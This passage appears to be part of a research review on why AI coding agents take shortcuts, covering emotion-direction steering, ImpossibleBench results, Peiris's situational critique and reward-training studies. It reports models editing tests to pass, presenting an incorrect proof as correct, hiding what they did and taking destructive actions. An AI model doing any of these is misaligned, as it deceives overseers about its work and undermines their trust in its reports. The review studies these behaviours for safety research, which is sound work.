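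Gemma-4-31B behaved more like Qwen on an ImpossibleBench task. Its shortcut rate was 42% without steering, 56% when the researchers added the direction and 20% when they subtracted it most strongly. Steering made no significant difference on a second set of tasks, where the agent had to write a business document and could take a shortcut by copying a competitor's version. The instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the competitor's file, and the researchers suggest that the direction matters only when a model knowingly breaks a rule.

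### An emotion or a situation

According to the Anthropic study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", patterns that influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, whether or not the model feels anything. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that the directions may represent the situation rather than an emotion. Desperate characters in stories usually have few options left, so a direction built from such stories could represent having few options. The model may simply have learned from human writing that people in that position take extreme measures.

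Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model had to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" direction rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The direction rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, and then the "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these changes follow the model's options, since it had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. The example is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a person who wrongly thinks she has solved a problem also feels satisfied.

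A second argument against the view that negative emotions drive misbehaviour is harder to answer. Directions for positive emotions made Claude Mythos Preview take destructive actions more often during its work, and directions for negative emotions made it take them less often. A direction for perfectionism, a character trait rather than an emotion, also made them less common. These results are the opposite of what that view predicts, but they make sense if the negative directions and perfectionism both represent a situation that calls for care. A defender could reply that fear makes people careful while desperation makes them reckless, but Peiris points out that a theory that assigns a different emotion to each result is hard to prove wrong.

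Peiris proposes two main tests that use sparse autoencoders, a method that finds recurring patterns in a model's activations without starting from a list of emotions. In the first, researchers could check whether, in runs that ended in shortcuts, patterns related to reward hacking appear before the "desperate" direction rises. If they appear earlier or at the same time, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. In the second, researchers could measure the emotion directions in cases where the model hid what it had done. If those directions stayed flat while patterns for concealment were strong, monitoring only emotions would miss the concealment.

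The order of events can't fully establish what causes the shortcuts, because a pattern can appear early without causing them. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They split the "going badly" direction into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder, then subtracted each part at the same dose. Subtracting the emotional part lowered Qwen's shortcut rate from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder lowered it only to 70%. This favours the emotional interpretation, but the emotion directions may represent situations, as Peiris suspects.

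A better test would build the directions from stories that share the same situation. For example, every story could have a character who has failed ten times and has one attempt left. The character would be calm in half the stories and desperate in the rest. If steering with the difference between the two sets still changed the shortcut rate, the situation alone could not explain the change.

Goldenberg and Gross set a higher standard, and would accept emotions in a language model if the directions caused lasting changes in how it processes information. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Anthropic's directions look more like learned concepts, which affect the next word as any other part of the context does. Qwen's "going badly" direction did stay high over many turns, but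 the record of Qwen's failures also stayed in the model's context, so the direction may have been a fresh response to that record each time.

### Lost hope, strain or no way out

Falling expectancy is the simplest explanation for a late shortcut. Each failure lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that honest work will succeed, while the shortcut remains almost certain to pass. But Qwen's shortcut rate on the first task ranged from 39% to 97% across moderate steering doses, even though it recognised at every one of those doses that the tests were impossible. Because its stated judgement of the chance of success stayed the same, steering must have changed something else, such as how readily the model broke an instruction.

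Repeated failure also seems to raise the shortcut rate only slightly. On the conflicting repairs in ImpossibleBench, the rate averaged across models was 33% with a single submission and 38% with several. Agents could run the tests themselves before submitting, so even a single submission could follow many failures. Ozer and Nti found no significant effect of repeated failure or a threatened shutdown after correcting for the number of statistical tests. However, they fixed the level of pressure for each run, so their result gives little evidence about failures that accumulate during a run.

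Evidence is mixed on whether agents take more shortcuts when tasks are harder. Zhong and colleagues found more shortcuts on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, whereas in *Coding or Cheating?* more models tended to take shortcuts on harder tasks. Both findings could be right. No task in ImpossibleBench has an honest solution, and an agent may discover this sooner when the task is otherwise easy. When an honest solution exists, greater difficulty lowers p.

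An agent that edits a test under strain somewhat resembles the air traffic controllers who switched to simpler methods in heavy traffic, although the controllers' methods were permitted. The comparison holds only if the shortcut saves the agent effort, which none of these studies measured. GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer, produced more honest solutions and took fewer shortcuts in response to the second random direction. This fits the idea, but it is one accidental result.

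The lack of an outside option is the explanation for shortcuts with the most direct support. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to exit, two models took shortcuts much less often. But the instructions told agents to exit if they found an error in the task, which may also have hinted that some tasks contained errors. Researchers could separate these effects by giving every agent the same warning about errors but letting only some of them exit.

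They could also offer Qwen the exit while steering it with the "going badly" direction. If the direction pushes the model towards any way out, adding it should make the model use the exit more. If it specifically encourages rule-breaking, the model should take more shortcuts even with the exit available.

### Shortcuts learned from reward

Training can lead an agent to take shortcuts even when it has not lost hope of success and is not under strain. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests, however it passed them, may simply have learned to do whatever passes. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B with rewards in coding environments that allowed shortcuts. The model's shortcut rate on ImpossibleBench's algorithm problems rose from 3% to 38%. They also trained copies of the model to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming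 evaluations, and then gave them the same reward training. Those copies still learned to take shortcuts on the coding tasks.

Differences in training would also explain why two models never took a shortcut on Ozer and Nti's tasks while another did so in 86% of runs, even though all faced the same contradictions.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that if a shortcut both ends an agent's "going badly" state and earns reward, reward training on very hard tasks could strengthen the link between failing and cheating. They expect shortcuts driven by this state to come late in long runs, after many failures. A general habit of passing tests by any means should also produce shortcuts early, before the agent has failed at anything. Researchers could check which behaviour training creates by saving copies of a model throughout reward training and recording how many times each copy fails before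 its first shortcut.
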